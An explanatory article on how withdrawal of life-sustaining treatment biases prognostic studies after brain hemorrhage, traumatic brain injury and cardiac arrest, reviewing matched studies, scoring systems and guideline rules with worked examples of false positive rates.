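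That protection is limited because the ICH Score gives no points for age below 80, so it treats patients aged 62 and 73 alike. It also gives one point for any coma score from 5 to 12. The score therefore misses much of the difference between the patients who entered the study and those who didn't. Intensive care had also improved since the 1990s, which would lower mortality regardless of how often doctors withdrew treatment.

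Selection and better care probably explain part of the 30-point gap, and the study can't show how much. But 17 of the 109 patients moved to comfort care during their hospital stay, so even the 20.2% may include deaths that followed withdrawal.

Morgenstern and colleagues also cite a study that compared California hospitals as well as individual patients. Even patients without DNR orders died more often in hospitals where early DNR orders were common. The researchers took frequent early orders as a sign of less intensive care overall. If they were right, Y1 also depends on the hospital, because "continued treatment" can be much more intensive in one hospital than in another.

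### A score built without early limits on care

*Severity assessment in maximally treated ICH patients* (Sembill, Gerner and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 583 patients treated at a German university hospital between 2007 and 2011. Doctors had limited care within 24 hours for 112 of them, in most cases by not starting further therapy. All 112 died, usually within two days. To try to keep these early limits on care from biasing a new score, the researchers excluded those patients and built the max-ICH score from the other 471.

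They first used the same division to test the old score. The ICH Score was better at identifying patients whose care doctors limited early (an AUC of 0.88) than at identifying patients who died (0.80). Among the 471 treated patients, its AUC for death fell to 0.67. Some fall is expected, because removing the sickest patients leaves a group whose risks are more similar and therefore harder to rank.

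The calibration error was more striking. For the 45 treated patients with an ICH Score of 4 or more, the predicted 30-day mortality was about 97%, but only 19 (42%) had died within three months. Doctors had chosen to treat these patients despite their high scores, perhaps because they saw reasons for hope.

To build the new score, Sembill and colleagues looked for measures that independently predicted an unfavorable outcome at 12 months, meaning death or at least moderately severe disability. They assigned each measure points according to how strongly it predicted that outcome.

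| What earns points | ICH Score (0–6) | max-ICH score (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or stroke severity | Glasgow Coma Scale 5–12: 1; 3–4: 2 | NIH Stroke Scale 7–13: 1; 14–20: 2; 21 or more: 3 |
| Age | 80 or over: 1 | 70–74: 1; 75–79: 2; 80 or over: 3 |
| Volume of blood | 30 cm³ or more: 1 | near the brain's surface, 30 cm³ or more: 1; elsewhere, 10 cm³ or more: 1 |
| Blood in the ventricles | 1 | 1 |
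| Bleeding in the brainstem or cerebellum | 1 | no points |
| Taking anticoagulant tablets | no points | 1 |

Among treated patients, the max-ICH score had an AUC of 0.81 for 12-month outcome, against 0.72 for the ICH Score. Testing a score on the patients used to build it overstates its accuracy, but Witsch and colleagues note that a later study fully validated max-ICH. The ICH Score implied certain death for 21 of the 583 patients, while the max-ICH score did so for 4.

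Coma depth and absent brainstem reflexes were strongly linked to early limits on care, yet neither improved the new score. Doctors may have given these signs too much weight. But they had limited care early for 75 of the 115 patients with absent brainstem reflexes, leaving only 40 to show how such patients fare under full treatment. Excluding patients whose care was limited removes misleading deaths from the data, but also many of the patients about whom doctors are most pessimistic. An alternative is statistical weighting, which counts some treated patients more heavily to represent similar patients whose care was withdrawn.

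### Matching patients by their chance of withdrawal

Researchers can also try to match each patient who died after withdrawal with a similar patient whose treatment continued. Sanders (2024) did this in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, using data from TRACK-TBI, a large American study of traumatic brain injury. The data covered 1,392 intensive care patients at 18 trauma centers, according to *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal of Life* (2024), a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the analysis.

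It is nearly impossible to find two patients who are alike in age, injury, background and everything else, so the researchers matched patients on one number, the propensity score. They used a model to estimate this score, which is the probability that a patient with given recorded characteristics would have treatment withdrawn. They then paired each patient who had died after withdrawal with a patient who had a similar score but had stayed on treatment.

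Two people with a score of 20% may differ, since one may be older and the other more badly injured. But if the model is good, the recorded characteristics should balance out over many pairs. The outcomes of the treated partners then serve as an estimate of Y1 for the patients who died after withdrawal.

The researchers matched 80 of the 90 patients who had died after withdrawal with similar treated patients. The other ten were the oldest and most severely injured, and no treated patient was similar enough to show what might have happened to them. The researchers sorted the pairs into three tiers by propensity score. *Life Support Withdrawn Too Soon in Severe TBI?* (2024), a news report on the study, gives the survival of the treated patients in each tier.

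| Estimated chance of withdrawal | Pairs | Treated partners alive at six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11% | 15 | 88% |
| 11–27% | 25 | 54% |
| 27–70% | 40 | 24% |

The researchers could follow 56 of the 80 partners to six months. Of these, 31 had died and 25 were alive. Four patients in the two lower tiers regained the level of function they had before the injury. In the highest tier, nobody had regained even partial independence by six months, but two patients had done so by a year.

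According to the study's abstract, more than 30% of survivors regained at least partial independence. The press release gives the figure as more than 40%. Since there were 25 survivors, these percentages correspond to at least 8 and at least 11 people, or roughly 14% to 20% of the 56 partners. In *Many families take patients off life support too soon after traumatic brain*, Rudy (2024) applied the 40% to everyone who stayed on life support, which at least doubles the true share.

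### The Pittsburgh study and slow recovery

Six months may be too soon to judge recovery from a severe brain injury. In January 2026, Shawn Eagle and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh published a matched comparison with 24 months of follow-up. *Pitt study underscores chance for independence after severe brain injury* (Troy, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 500 patients treated at one hospital between 2002 and 2018. About 38% of the patients who were fully dependent three months after injury had gained partial independence by two years, meaning they could spend at least eight hours a day alone. About 13% made that gain in the second year.

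UPMC (2026), the hospital system where the study took place, opens its press release by saying that more than one in three critically ill patients could have achieved partial independence if treatment had continued. But the 38% figure covers only patients who were still alive after three months. The share among all patients who died after withdrawal would be lower, because some of them would have died in the first three months even with treatment. Eagle and colleagues note that even among survivors, only a minority regain partial independence.

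In UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), Eagle says that patients who recover well often don't follow commands until nearly two weeks after injury, while national data suggest that withdrawal often happens within three days. A doctor who waits three days for signs of recovery could therefore give a poor prognosis to a patient who is recovering at a normal pace.

Pittsburgh also contributed patients to TRACK-TBI, so the two studies are not fully independent. A family may reasonably decide that the patient would not have wanted two years of dependence for a less than even chance of partial independence.

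### Evidence that the forecasts were accurate

Weimer, Nowacki and Frontera (2016) reached a very different conclusion in *Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Therapy in Patients With Intracranial Hemorrhage*, a study of 383 patients with bleeding in or around the brain at one neurological intensive care unit. Doctors withdrew treatment from 26 of them, and all 26 died. The researchers built models from the patients who continued treatment to estimate what would have happened to the 26 if their treatment had continued.

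With continued treatment, the median predicted risk of dying in hospital was only 35%, but the median predicted risk of being dead or severely disabled at 12 months was 98%. Weimer and colleagues concluded that withdrawal may have caused some early deaths but may not have been a self-fulfilling prophecy, because nearly all of these patients would have had a poor outcome anyway. These cases were like Avery's in that the predictions were operative, in Mertens's terms, although some of the patients would have lived longer.

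The table compares this result with TRACK-TBI and with a matched analysis by Sembill and colleagues of the German patients whose doctors limited care early.

| Study | Patients with estimates | Estimated survival with treatment | Estimated better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sembill and colleagues | 69 of 112 | 51% | 19% able at least to walk without another person's help |
| Sanders | 80 of 90, with 56 partners followed | 45% at six months | 14–20% at least partly independent |
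| Weimer and colleagues | 26 | median chance of 65% of leaving hospital alive | median chance of 2% of avoiding death and severe disability at 12 months |

All three analyses suggest that many of these patients would have survived for a time but that most would not have regained independence. Their estimates differ on the size of the minority who would have done well, which is the group that contains the false positives.

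Part of the disagreement may come from treatment policy. Weimer's unit withdrew treatment from 7% of its patients. Doctors withdrew support from 26% of Becker's patients, and the German hospital limited care for 19% within the first day. A unit that rarely withdraws treatment can reserve withdrawal for the clearest cases. Weimer's patients also had a different mix of hemorrhages, which may explain some of the difference. Weimer's result is good evidence that doctors can decide accurately when to withdraw treatment, but it doesn't show that doctors elsewhere, with a lower threshold for withdrawal, are as accurate.

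The 98% figure is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from models fitted to patients whose doctors had continued treatment, and few of those patients may have been as ill as the 26. Weimer and colleagues checked the predictions against 20 matched patients who had continued treatment, and the predictions fitted the actual outcomes. But 20 patients are too few to rule out a modest error, such as a true rate of good recovery closer to 10% than 2%.

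### Reasons for withdrawal that the records leave out

Matching can only balance factors that the researchers recorded. Suppose 200 patients have the same propensity score, but brain swelling gets worse on day four in 100 of them. The doctors see this, but it isn't in the research database. With continued treatment, 10% of the patients with worse swelling would recover, compared with 50% of the others. Doctors withdraw treatment from 80 of the patients with worse swelling and 20 of the others.

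Of the 100 patients who stay on treatment, 20 have worse swelling, and 2 of those 20 recover. Of the other 80, 40 recover. A matched analysis would therefore estimate that 42% of the withdrawn patients could have recovered. The true figure is 18%, because most of the withdrawn patients had the worse swelling.

The TRACK-TBI analysis is open to this error. Its propensity score used information from the day of admission or the day after, but half of the withdrawals came more than five days after injury. By then, doctors had seen days of change that the score did not include. The lowest tier needs particular caution because its patients had at most an 11% estimated chance of withdrawal, yet doctors and families stopped their treatment, so an unrecorded reason is especially likely. Their partners also had the best survival.

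Timing can also bias the result in the other direction. A patient whose treatment stopped on day ten had already survived ten days, while the matched patient who stayed on treatment may have died on day two. That would make the estimate of recovery too low. In the study by Weimer and colleagues, unrecorded bad signs would strengthen the conclusion, because the 26 patients would then have been even worse off than the models predicted.

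Ariane Lewis, a neurocritical care specialist quoted in *Life Support Withdrawn Too Soon in Severe TBI?*, points out that the TRACK-TBI analysis left out patients' earlier statements about quality of life, religion and other medical problems. If a patient refuses life support for reasons unrelated to the injury, the matched partner can still give a fair estimate of recovery. But the death is not evidence of a mistaken forecast, because the patient might have refused treatment even with a favorable one. In the German study, 9 of the 69 matched patients had refused further treatment in an advance directive. Sembill and colleagues subtracted all nine from the 35 potential survivors, leaving 26 who may have lost a chance of survival without having refused treatment.

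Values and circumstances influence withdrawal. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment and Hospice Referral* examined 4,121 American patients with severe traumatic brain injury. After adjustment for risk, the odds of withdrawal for non-Hispanic Black patients were about half those for non-Hispanic White patients. John Kanter, a neurosurgeon at UPMC, says that survival can even depend on which doctor is on call. That is alarming for patients but useful to researchers, because patients with the same prospects may be treated differently by chance.

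In MUSC Health's *New research may help families and doctors make life or death decisions* (2024), neurointensivist Julio Chalela objects that the TRACK-TBI researchers only inferred what would have happened if treatment had continued. He would have preferred a study that paired patients and followed them forward in time. Such a study would be better because it could record why each family and doctor chose to stop treatment, but it would still compare patients whose families and doctors had made different choices, perhaps for good reasons. After cardiac arrest, researchers have matched patients whose treatment was withdrawn with patients from places where doctors do not withdraw it, so no patient stayed on treatment because of a doctor's forecast.

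## What withdrawal studies found after cardiac arrest

European doctors use an agreed set of tests to forecast recovery from coma after cardiac arrest, so researchers can match patients from different countries on the same tests.

### How doctors predict recovery from coma

*European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025* (Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues, 2025) advises doctors to wait at least 72 hours after the arrest before settling on a prognosis. Most patients who will recover well wake up by then. The wait also gives sedatives time to wear off, since a sedated patient can look like one with severe brain damage. Even propofol, a short-acting sedative, has a half-life of up to 4.7 hours and takes about five half-lives to clear, so doctors usually need to stop it at least 24 hours before the examination.

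The tests can reveal six unfavorable signs.

| Kind of test | Unfavorable sign | When it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Pupils don't react to light and eyes don't blink when touched | at 72 hours or later |
| Examination | Continuous jerking of the whole body for at least 30 minutes | within 72 hours |
| Electrical | Brain activity on the EEG is almost flat, or alternates between flat stretches and bursts | after 24 hours |
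| Electrical | No response on either side of the brain's surface to stimulation of a nerve at the wrist | at 24 hours or later |
| Blood | More than 60 micrograms per liter of neuron-specific enolase (NSE), a protein that damaged nerve cells release | at 48 or 72 hours, or both |
| Scan | Widespread damage from lack of oxygen on CT or MRI | MRI on days 2 to 7; repeat CT at 72 to 96 hours if the first was clear |

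No single sign is reliable enough to predict a poor outcome on its own. In a study of 845 patients, about 7% of those who recovered well had shown one of the EEG patterns in the table, as judged by local hospitals (a specificity of 93%). Since 2021, the European guideline has therefore recommended that doctors find at least two unfavorable signs before predicting a poor outcome. If a patient does not meet the criteria, the prognosis is indeterminate, and doctors should keep observing and re-examining the patient.

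Requiring two signs helps most when the tests fail for different reasons. If two tests each wrongly predicted a poor outcome for 5% of the patients who would recover, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong for only 0.25% of them. But lingering sedation can suppress both the EEG and the eye reflexes in the same patient.

The 2025 revision kept the 72-hour wait and the two-sign rule. It extended the assessment to every patient who cannot obey commands, whereas the 2021 version had covered only those with the weakest responses to pain. It also gave clearer timing for CT and the nerve test. The largest change was a list of favorable signs for doctors to look for when the unfavorable ones are inconclusive: purposeful movement in response to pain, a normal NSE level, a continuous EEG without abnormal discharges, and an MRI without signs of fresh damage.

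Part of the evidence for this change came from *Prediction of good functional outcome decreases diagnostic uncertainty in unconscious survivors* (Lagebrant, Sandroni and colleagues, 2025). Using the broader entry rule and the favorable signs reduced the share of assessed patients with an indeterminate prognosis from 58% to 36%. Among those who remained indeterminate, 49% of patients with neither favorable nor unfavorable signs recovered well, compared with 7% of those with one unfavorable sign and no favorable ones.

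Many prognoses were indeterminate because tests were missing. Of the patients whose prognosis remained indeterminate, 48% had no NSE sample, 80% had no EEG and 97% had no MRI. Easier access to tests may help. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* links on-site NSE testing to better adherence to the guidelines.

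### Matching with patients in Korea and Italy

*Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the same four groups of patients to estimate the harm from withdrawal. Two groups came from large international trials of temperature control, TTM and TTM2, in which doctors could withdraw treatment after a formal assessment. The researchers selected 497 trial patients whose doctors stopped treatment more than 72 hours after the arrest, at least partly because they expected a poor neurological outcome. Half of these withdrawals came more than 143 hours (almost six days) after the arrest.

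The researchers drew controls from 975 patients in a Korean registry and 245 in an Italian study, whose doctors rarely or never withdrew treatment. They matched patients by propensity score and required each pair to have the same number of unfavorable signs. A good outcome meant independence in basic daily activities six months later.

| Matched patients | Pairs | Good outcome: withdrawn | Good outcome: controls | Alive but dependent: withdrawn | Alive but dependent: controls |
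|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more signs, Korea | 133 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 (15%) |
| Two or more signs, Italy | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 (25%) |
| Any number of signs, Korea | 298 | 1 (0.3%) | 55 (18%) | 4 (1%) | 41 (14%) |
| Any number of signs, Italy | 166 | 0 | 43 (26%) | 2 (1%) | 37 (22%) |

Using controls from places where nobody withdraws treatment reduces the error caused by unrecorded reasons for withdrawal, but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example of unrecorded brain swelling, matching within the hospital gave an estimated recovery rate of 42% when the true rate was 18%. With controls from these other places, half would have the worse swelling and 30% overall would recover. That estimate is closer but still too high, because the doctors had seen the swelling and withdrew treatment more often from patients in whom it was worse.

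### No good recoveries with two unfavorable signs

Of the 497 patients, 303 had at least two unfavorable signs. The evidence about their forecasts comes from the matched controls. None of these controls recovered well, even though their treatment continued.

Seeing no good recoveries doesn't rule out a small chance of one. If each patient's true chance of a good recovery is p, the chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the "rule of three". For the 133 Korean controls, the upper 95% bound on p is about 3/133, or 2.3%. For all 202 matched controls, it is about 1.5%. The Korean and Italian groups also included unmatched patients with two signs. Including them, none of 413 patients recovered well, which lowers the bound to about 0.7%. These bounds account for chance but not for bias in how the groups were put together.

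Lagebrant and colleagues call the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy in these patients negligible. The risk looks low, but doctors may want stronger proof. In a survey of 640 healthcare providers cited by Nolan and colleagues, 51% said they would accept a false positive rate of no more than 0.1% for withdrawal. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low would take about 3,000 patients who recovered well, none of whom had shown two unfavorable signs. Three earlier studies of the 2021 rule, with 1,791 patients in total, also found no false positives, but the upper limits of their confidence intervals were as high as 3.7%. One of the three used the same Korean registry, so it is not independent confirmation.

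In the prediction study by Lagebrant and colleagues, four of the 874 patients with two or more recorded signs recovered well. The researchers checked the original reports and found that three of the four had misrecorded test results. The fourth had a flat EEG at 68 hours and no eye reflexes on day four, but the reflexes had returned by 172 hours, when doctors no longer suspected lingering sedation. A two-sign rule can miss errors like this one, in which both signs mislead for the same reason.

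All four appear to have been trial patients who stayed on treatment. The matched study included trial patients only if their treatment stopped, so these four could not appear in its results. Their doctors had not classified any of them as likely to do badly, but a model applying the rule to the recorded results would have marked all four as hopeless. Four in 874 is about 0.5%, and the true figure may be higher because some of the other patients had treatment withdrawn.

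### Patients without two unfavorable signs

The abstract of the matched study reports good outcomes in 0.3% versus 18–26% of patients with an indeterminate prognosis. But the tables show that these percentages cover all matched patients, about half of whom had two or more unfavorable signs.

The difference among indeterminate patients must therefore be larger. No control with two signs recovered well, so all 55 good outcomes in the matched Korean group came from the other 148 patients, a rate of about 37%. In the Italian group, 43 of 94 recovered well, or about 46%. According to the abstract, up to 18% of indeterminate patients might have recovered well without withdrawal. But that estimate, calculated by weighting the controls to resemble the withdrawn patients, also covers everyone whose treatment stopped. It amounts to 85 to 88 people.

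These rates may be too high for a different reason. The matching did not account for whether a control was still unconscious when the other patient's treatment stopped. According to Nolan and colleagues, patients who wake typically do so within three or four days, but half of the withdrawals came after almost six days. A control who woke on day four could therefore have been matched with a patient who was still in a coma on day six.

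The results by timing fit this concern. Among controls matched to patients with later withdrawals, 23–30% recovered well, compared with 10–15% of controls matched to patients with earlier withdrawals. But patients with later withdrawals also had fewer unfavorable signs, which could explain some of the difference.

But early waking can't explain all the recoveries. The prediction study followed 1,205 patients who had weak responses to pain on day four and an indeterminate prognosis under the 2021 rule. About 36% had a good outcome, even though doctors could withdraw treatment from many of them. So an indeterminate prognosis on day four is far from hopeless, but this result doesn't show how many patients still in a coma on day six would recover.

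### What experts thought of patients who had died

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) used experts' judgments of what would have happened if treatment had continued. The study covered 2,391 patients who arrived in a coma at one Pittsburgh hospital between 2010 and 2022. The researchers considered the outcome with full treatment uncertain for 1,431 patients who died. The abstract describes all of these as deaths after withdrawal, but 564 of them were from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included those 564 because doctors might have held back some treatments.

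The researchers recruited 38 experts and presented each case by video to three or four of them, with the original brain scans and EEGs. The experts could ask questions, and then each separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left the hospital alive.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert gave this or higher | All experts gave this or higher |
|---|---|---|
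| 1% | 63.8% of cases | 15.9% of cases |
| 5% | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The finding that at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more in 63.8% of cases depends heavily on that low threshold. If all 1,431 patients had had exactly a 1% chance, only about 14 would have recovered. Asking several experts also raises the figure. If three experts each had an independent 25% chance of giving an estimate of 1% or more, at least one would do so in 58% of cases. The median estimate was below 1%, even though recovery included leaving the hospital conscious but dependent on others.

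However, the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates. Their experience also couldn't show them how patients whose treatment was stopped would have fared if it had continued. The researchers tested the experts by mixing in 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcomes. The experts recognized these patients easily, putting each one's chance of recovery above 25%. But these patients' records ran up to discharge and probably included signs of waking, which made them easier to judge than patients whose records ended when treatment was withdrawn.

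The experts often disagreed. In 47.9% of cases, some put the chance of recovery below 1% and others put it at 1% or above. In 18.9%, their answers were at least three steps apart on a seven-step scale.

In this study, the experts agreed that the chance was above 1% in 15.9% of cases and below 1% in 36.2%. Lagebrant and colleagues mistakenly cite it as showing agreement on a chance above 1% in one-third of cases.

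Both studies found many patients with almost no prospect of recovery and others whose prospects were unclear. The matched study suggests that 17–18% of patients whose treatment stopped would have recovered, while most experts' estimates were below 1%. The studies defined recovery differently, and their patients also differed, since many in Pittsburgh died of organ failure. The matched estimate is probably too high because some controls may have woken early, and the experts may have been too pessimistic because they knew the outcomes. The true share probably lies between the two estimates, but neither study shows where.

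### Withdrawal before 72 hours

The two-sign rule can't protect patients if doctors withdraw treatment before they can apply it. In Pittsburgh, the median time to withdrawal for an expected poor neurological outcome was 76 hours, so nearly half of these withdrawals came before the recommended wait was over. Nolan and colleagues describe a study of nine American hospitals in which the rate of early withdrawal ranged from 20% to 60%. The rate was lower where doctors consulted neurologists more often.

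*Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common* compared patients whose treatment stopped early with matched patients whose treatment did not. Everyone in the early withdrawal group died, while 21% of the matched patients had a good outcome. The researchers estimated that 19% of the early withdrawal group would also have had a good outcome if treatment had continued. As in the other matched studies, unrecorded reasons for withdrawal could make this estimate too high, but early decisions also rest on weaker evidence. Wahlster, Danielson and colleagues (2022) found in *Factors Associated with Early Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatments* that patients had often received sedatives before early withdrawal, which may have distorted their examinations.

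Trials can make this problem look smaller than it is in ordinary practice, because their protocols discourage early withdrawal. In the two temperature trials, only 39 patients had treatment withdrawn for neurological reasons within 72 hours. The protocol in *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* rules out withdrawal for neurological reasons alone during the same period.

Some patients need much longer than 72 hours to wake. Nolan and colleagues cite three studies in which 22% to 34% of patients woke at least 48 hours after sedation stopped, the last of them on day 23. Between 73% and 90% of these patients recovered well. A patient's chance of waking falls as the coma continues, but unconsciousness at 72 hours is not itself one of the unfavorable signs.

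### Survivors with severe disability

Continued treatment also leaves more people alive with severe brain damage. Among the matched controls with two or more unfavorable signs, 15% in Korea and 25% in Italy were alive but dependent at six months, while every matched patient in the withdrawal group had died. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that 69 (23%) of the 303 patients with two signs whose treatment was withdrawn would have survived in this condition if treatment had continued.

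That estimate is rough. The same method, using the Korean controls, predicts only 61 such survivors among all 496 withdrawn patients in that analysis, even though those 496 include the group with two signs. The researchers warn that few controls had a high estimated chance of withdrawal, so a handful of patients can change the result considerably.

The share of survivors in a vegetative state, which some families would consider worse than death, nevertheless differs greatly between countries. Nolan and colleagues compare a northern European study, in which 1 of 243 survivors was in a vegetative state at six months, with an Italian study, in which 61 of 195 were.

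For patients with two unfavorable signs, the choice is mostly between death and survival with severe disability, so a forecast of a poor outcome would almost always be correct whether or not treatment continued. When the prognosis is indeterminate, continued treatment offers a real chance of independence but can also lead to survival with severe disability. Among all matched controls, regardless of their signs, 55 Korean patients recovered well and 41 survived but were dependent on others. In Italy, 43 recovered well and 37 survived but were dependent.

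## How withdrawal removes false alarms from the error rate

Researchers could check the two-sign rule on Korean and Italian patients whose treatment continued. Most researchers studying a prognostic test have no such group, so they calculate the test's error rate partly from patients who died after doctors stopped treatment.

Suppose a test marks 300 of 1,000 coma patients as hopeless. With continued treatment, 30 of these 300 would recover, and so would 400 of the other 700. The test wrongly marks 30 of the 430 patients who would recover, a false positive rate of 7.0%. Now suppose doctors withdraw treatment from some of the marked patients, chosen at random, and all of those patients die.

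| Marked patients withdrawn | Marked patients who recover | Other patients who recover | Measured false positive rate | Marked patients with a poor outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 400 | 30/430 = 7.0% | 90% |
| Half | 15 | 400 | 15/415 = 3.6% | 95% |
| 90% | 3 | 400 | 3/403 = 0.7% | 99% |
| All | 0 | 400 | 0/400 = 0% | 100% |

The test is the same in every row. When doctors withdraw treatment from 90% of the marked patients, 27 of the 30 false positives die, and the study counts them as correct forecasts. In that row, doctors withdraw treatment from 27% of all the patients, which is lower than the rate in practice: *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, an American guideline, reports withdrawal from 40–80% of comatose survivors.

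Leaving the withdrawn patients out of the analysis doesn't correct the false positive rate. The remaining 730 patients still include 3 false positives and 400 other recoveries, which gives 3/403 again. Exclusion does restore the true share of marked patients who recover. Of the 30 who stayed on treatment, 3 recovered, which is 10%, the same as 30 of 300. A researcher could work back from that 10% to the true false positive rate, but only if doctors really had chosen at random which marked patients stayed on treatment.

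Doctors may keep treating the marked patients who look most likely to recover. If 12 of the 30 false positives stayed on treatment instead of 3, the measured rate would be 12/412, or 2.9%. Doctors may also stop treating unmarked patients. Witsch and colleagues point out that decisions against a model's forecast can make the model look worse than it is, so the size of the bias is hard to determine. The measured false positive rate is too low whenever doctors stop treatment more often for the false positives than for the other patients who would have recovered.

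### Larger studies

A larger study makes the underestimated error rate look more certain. If doctors withdraw treatment from 90% of marked patients, a study of 1,000 patients gives a rate of 0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.2%. With 10,000 patients, the interval narrows to between 0.5% and 1.1%. The true rate, 7.0%, is far above both intervals.

If doctors withdraw treatment from every marked patient, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of 0.75% in a study of 1,000 patients and 0.075% in a study of 10,000. The larger study would therefore seem to meet the 0.1% limit that half of surveyed healthcare providers wanted, even though the test wrongly marks one in fourteen of the people who would recover.

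In *Prognostication in comatose survivors of cardiac arrest* (2014), Sandroni, Cariou and colleagues reviewed 73 studies for a European advisory statement and graded precision and bias separately. They marked a study down for imprecision if the upper limit of its false positive rate exceeded 5%. They marked it down for bias if the treating doctors knew the test result, and further if the doctors used that result to decide whether to withdraw treatment. They graded almost every study as low or very low quality, mainly because of the risk of self-fulfilling predictions.

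The statement still called a test robust if several studies from at least three research groups found a false positive rate below 5% with a narrow interval. Repeating a study guards against chance and one group's mistakes, but it helps little if all the groups work in hospitals that withdraw treatment after the same result. The same tension appears in a later review, *Prediction of poor neurological outcome in comatose survivors of cardiac arrest* (2020), which rated the risk of bias as high for every predictor, yet concluded that tests have the potential to predict a poor outcome without false positives.

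### Why a death after withdrawal is not evidence

Mertens and colleagues stress that once doctors have acted on a forecast, even a correct one like Avery's is not evidence that the test is accurate. An outcome supports a forecast only if it is more likely when the forecast is correct than when it is wrong, and patients almost always die after withdrawal either way.

Withdrawing treatment reduces how much evidence a study contains about false alarms. Suppose a test predicts that 300 patients won't recover, doctors withdraw treatment from 270, and none of the other 30 recovers. The researchers could report no recoveries among 300 patients, which by the rule of three would put the upper limit on the chance of recovery at about 1%. But only the 30 patients who stayed on treatment could have proved the test wrong, so the limit should be about 10%.

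Mertens and colleagues conclude that researchers should hesitate to state a precise false positive rate if forecasts led to any of the withdrawals. The 30 marked patients who stayed on treatment are still informative, but they may be too few to support doctors' confidence in the test.

### How hidden errors affect new tests

Mertens and colleagues describe three ways an older test's mistakes can remain undetected even when a better test exists.

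When doctors act on an established test, they can change the outcomes that researchers use to judge a new one. Suppose doctors follow the test in the example and withdraw treatment from all 300 marked patients, while researchers run a perfect new test without showing doctors the results. The new test correctly predicts that 430 patients would recover with treatment. Thirty of them die after withdrawal because the old test wrongly marked them, so researchers count those 30 predictions as errors. A rival test that repeated the old test's 30 mistakes but was otherwise perfect would be recorded as having no errors.

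Withdrawal based on the old test can also hide the new test's false positives, but only in patients whom both tests get wrong. Suppose the new test wrongly marks 43 of the 430 patients who would recover, a rate of 10%. If these include all 30 of the old test's false positives, only 13 survive to be counted as errors, and the measured rate is 13/400, or about 3%. If the tests err independently, about 3 of the 43 die after withdrawal, and the measured rate is 40/400, still 10%. Mertens and colleagues say that new tests will probably look more accurate than they are, and this is most likely for tests that share a weakness with the old one, such as sensitivity to sedatives. A blood test, which sedatives probably don't affect, should share fewer errors with a bedside examination.

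Doctors may also see the new test's results during the study, because an experimental EEG system is at the bedside or because they are among the researchers. If they suspect that a certain pattern means a poor outcome, that suspicion can influence the decision to withdraw treatment, and the patient's death then appears to confirm the suspicion. Sandroni and colleagues found that only 9 of the 73 studies they reviewed (12%) reported hiding the tested result from the treating team, and three of the nine came from one research group. In two others, researchers hid an early nerve test but showed doctors a repeat test if the patient stayed in a coma. Of the 37 studies that described a withdrawal policy, 14 had one that relied at least partly on a test under investigation.

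Having outside experts reread the tests doesn't solve this. In *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, raters who know nothing else about the patient assess the brain scans and EEGs. But the treating doctors have already seen their own hospital's reading of the same recordings, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Finally, when hospitals adopt the new test, its hidden false positives enter the data used to train the next version. Mertens and colleagues recommend not training on such data where possible, but they recognize that this may leave data from too few patients.

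### The disputed error rate of the nerve test

To show that established tests make mistakes, Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7% for the nerve test, in which doctors stimulate the wrist and look for a response at the brain's surface. The figure comes from *Estimating the False Positive Rate of Absent Somatosensory Evoked Potentials* (Amorim, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2018), which pooled 35 studies. Of the 594 patients in those studies who had no response, 14 (2.4%) recovered well. Only 14 of the studies allowed an estimate of how often doctors had withdrawn treatment from such patients. The average rate was 80% and the median was 100%, so at least half of these 14 studies had almost no chance of finding a false positive.

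Adjusting for a withdrawal rate of 80% raised the estimate to 7.7%, with an interval of 4% to 13%. This figure appears to be the share of patients without a response who would recover, although the researchers call it a false positive rate. In the worked example, that share is 30/300, or 10%, while the false positive rate is 7.0%.

Rothstein (2019), in *SSEP retains its value as predictor of poor outcome following cardiac arrest*, disputes all 14 recoveries and argues that the true rate approaches zero. In three cases, the original researchers later decided that electrical noise had made the recordings unreadable. One patient had survived a hanging, and the neck injury may have blocked the signal. For several others, nobody had recorded a core body temperature, and severe cold can abolish the response. Rothstein also cites autopsies of seven patients without a response, all of whom had widespread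 cell death in the brain's outer layer. The autopsy findings don't depend on who survived withdrawal, but we can't use seven deaths to estimate how often patients without a response would live.

These objections weaken the 7.7% estimate, but they don't establish a rate near zero. A missing temperature reading isn't evidence that the patient was cold. If a hospital misreads noise as an absent response and stops treatment, the test result is still a false positive. Rothstein reports that five experts agreed only moderately on whether a response was present. He also relies on two large reviews that found no false positives, but the studies in them are open to the bias that Amorim and colleagues tried to remove.

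*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The study followed 101 German patients who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. The table shows how often each sign pointed to a poor outcome in patients who recovered well.

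| Unfavorable sign | Latest result within 7 days | Latest result within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| No eye reflexes | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Flat or burst-like EEG | 2 of 19 (11%) | 0 of 20 |
| No response to the nerve test | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 |

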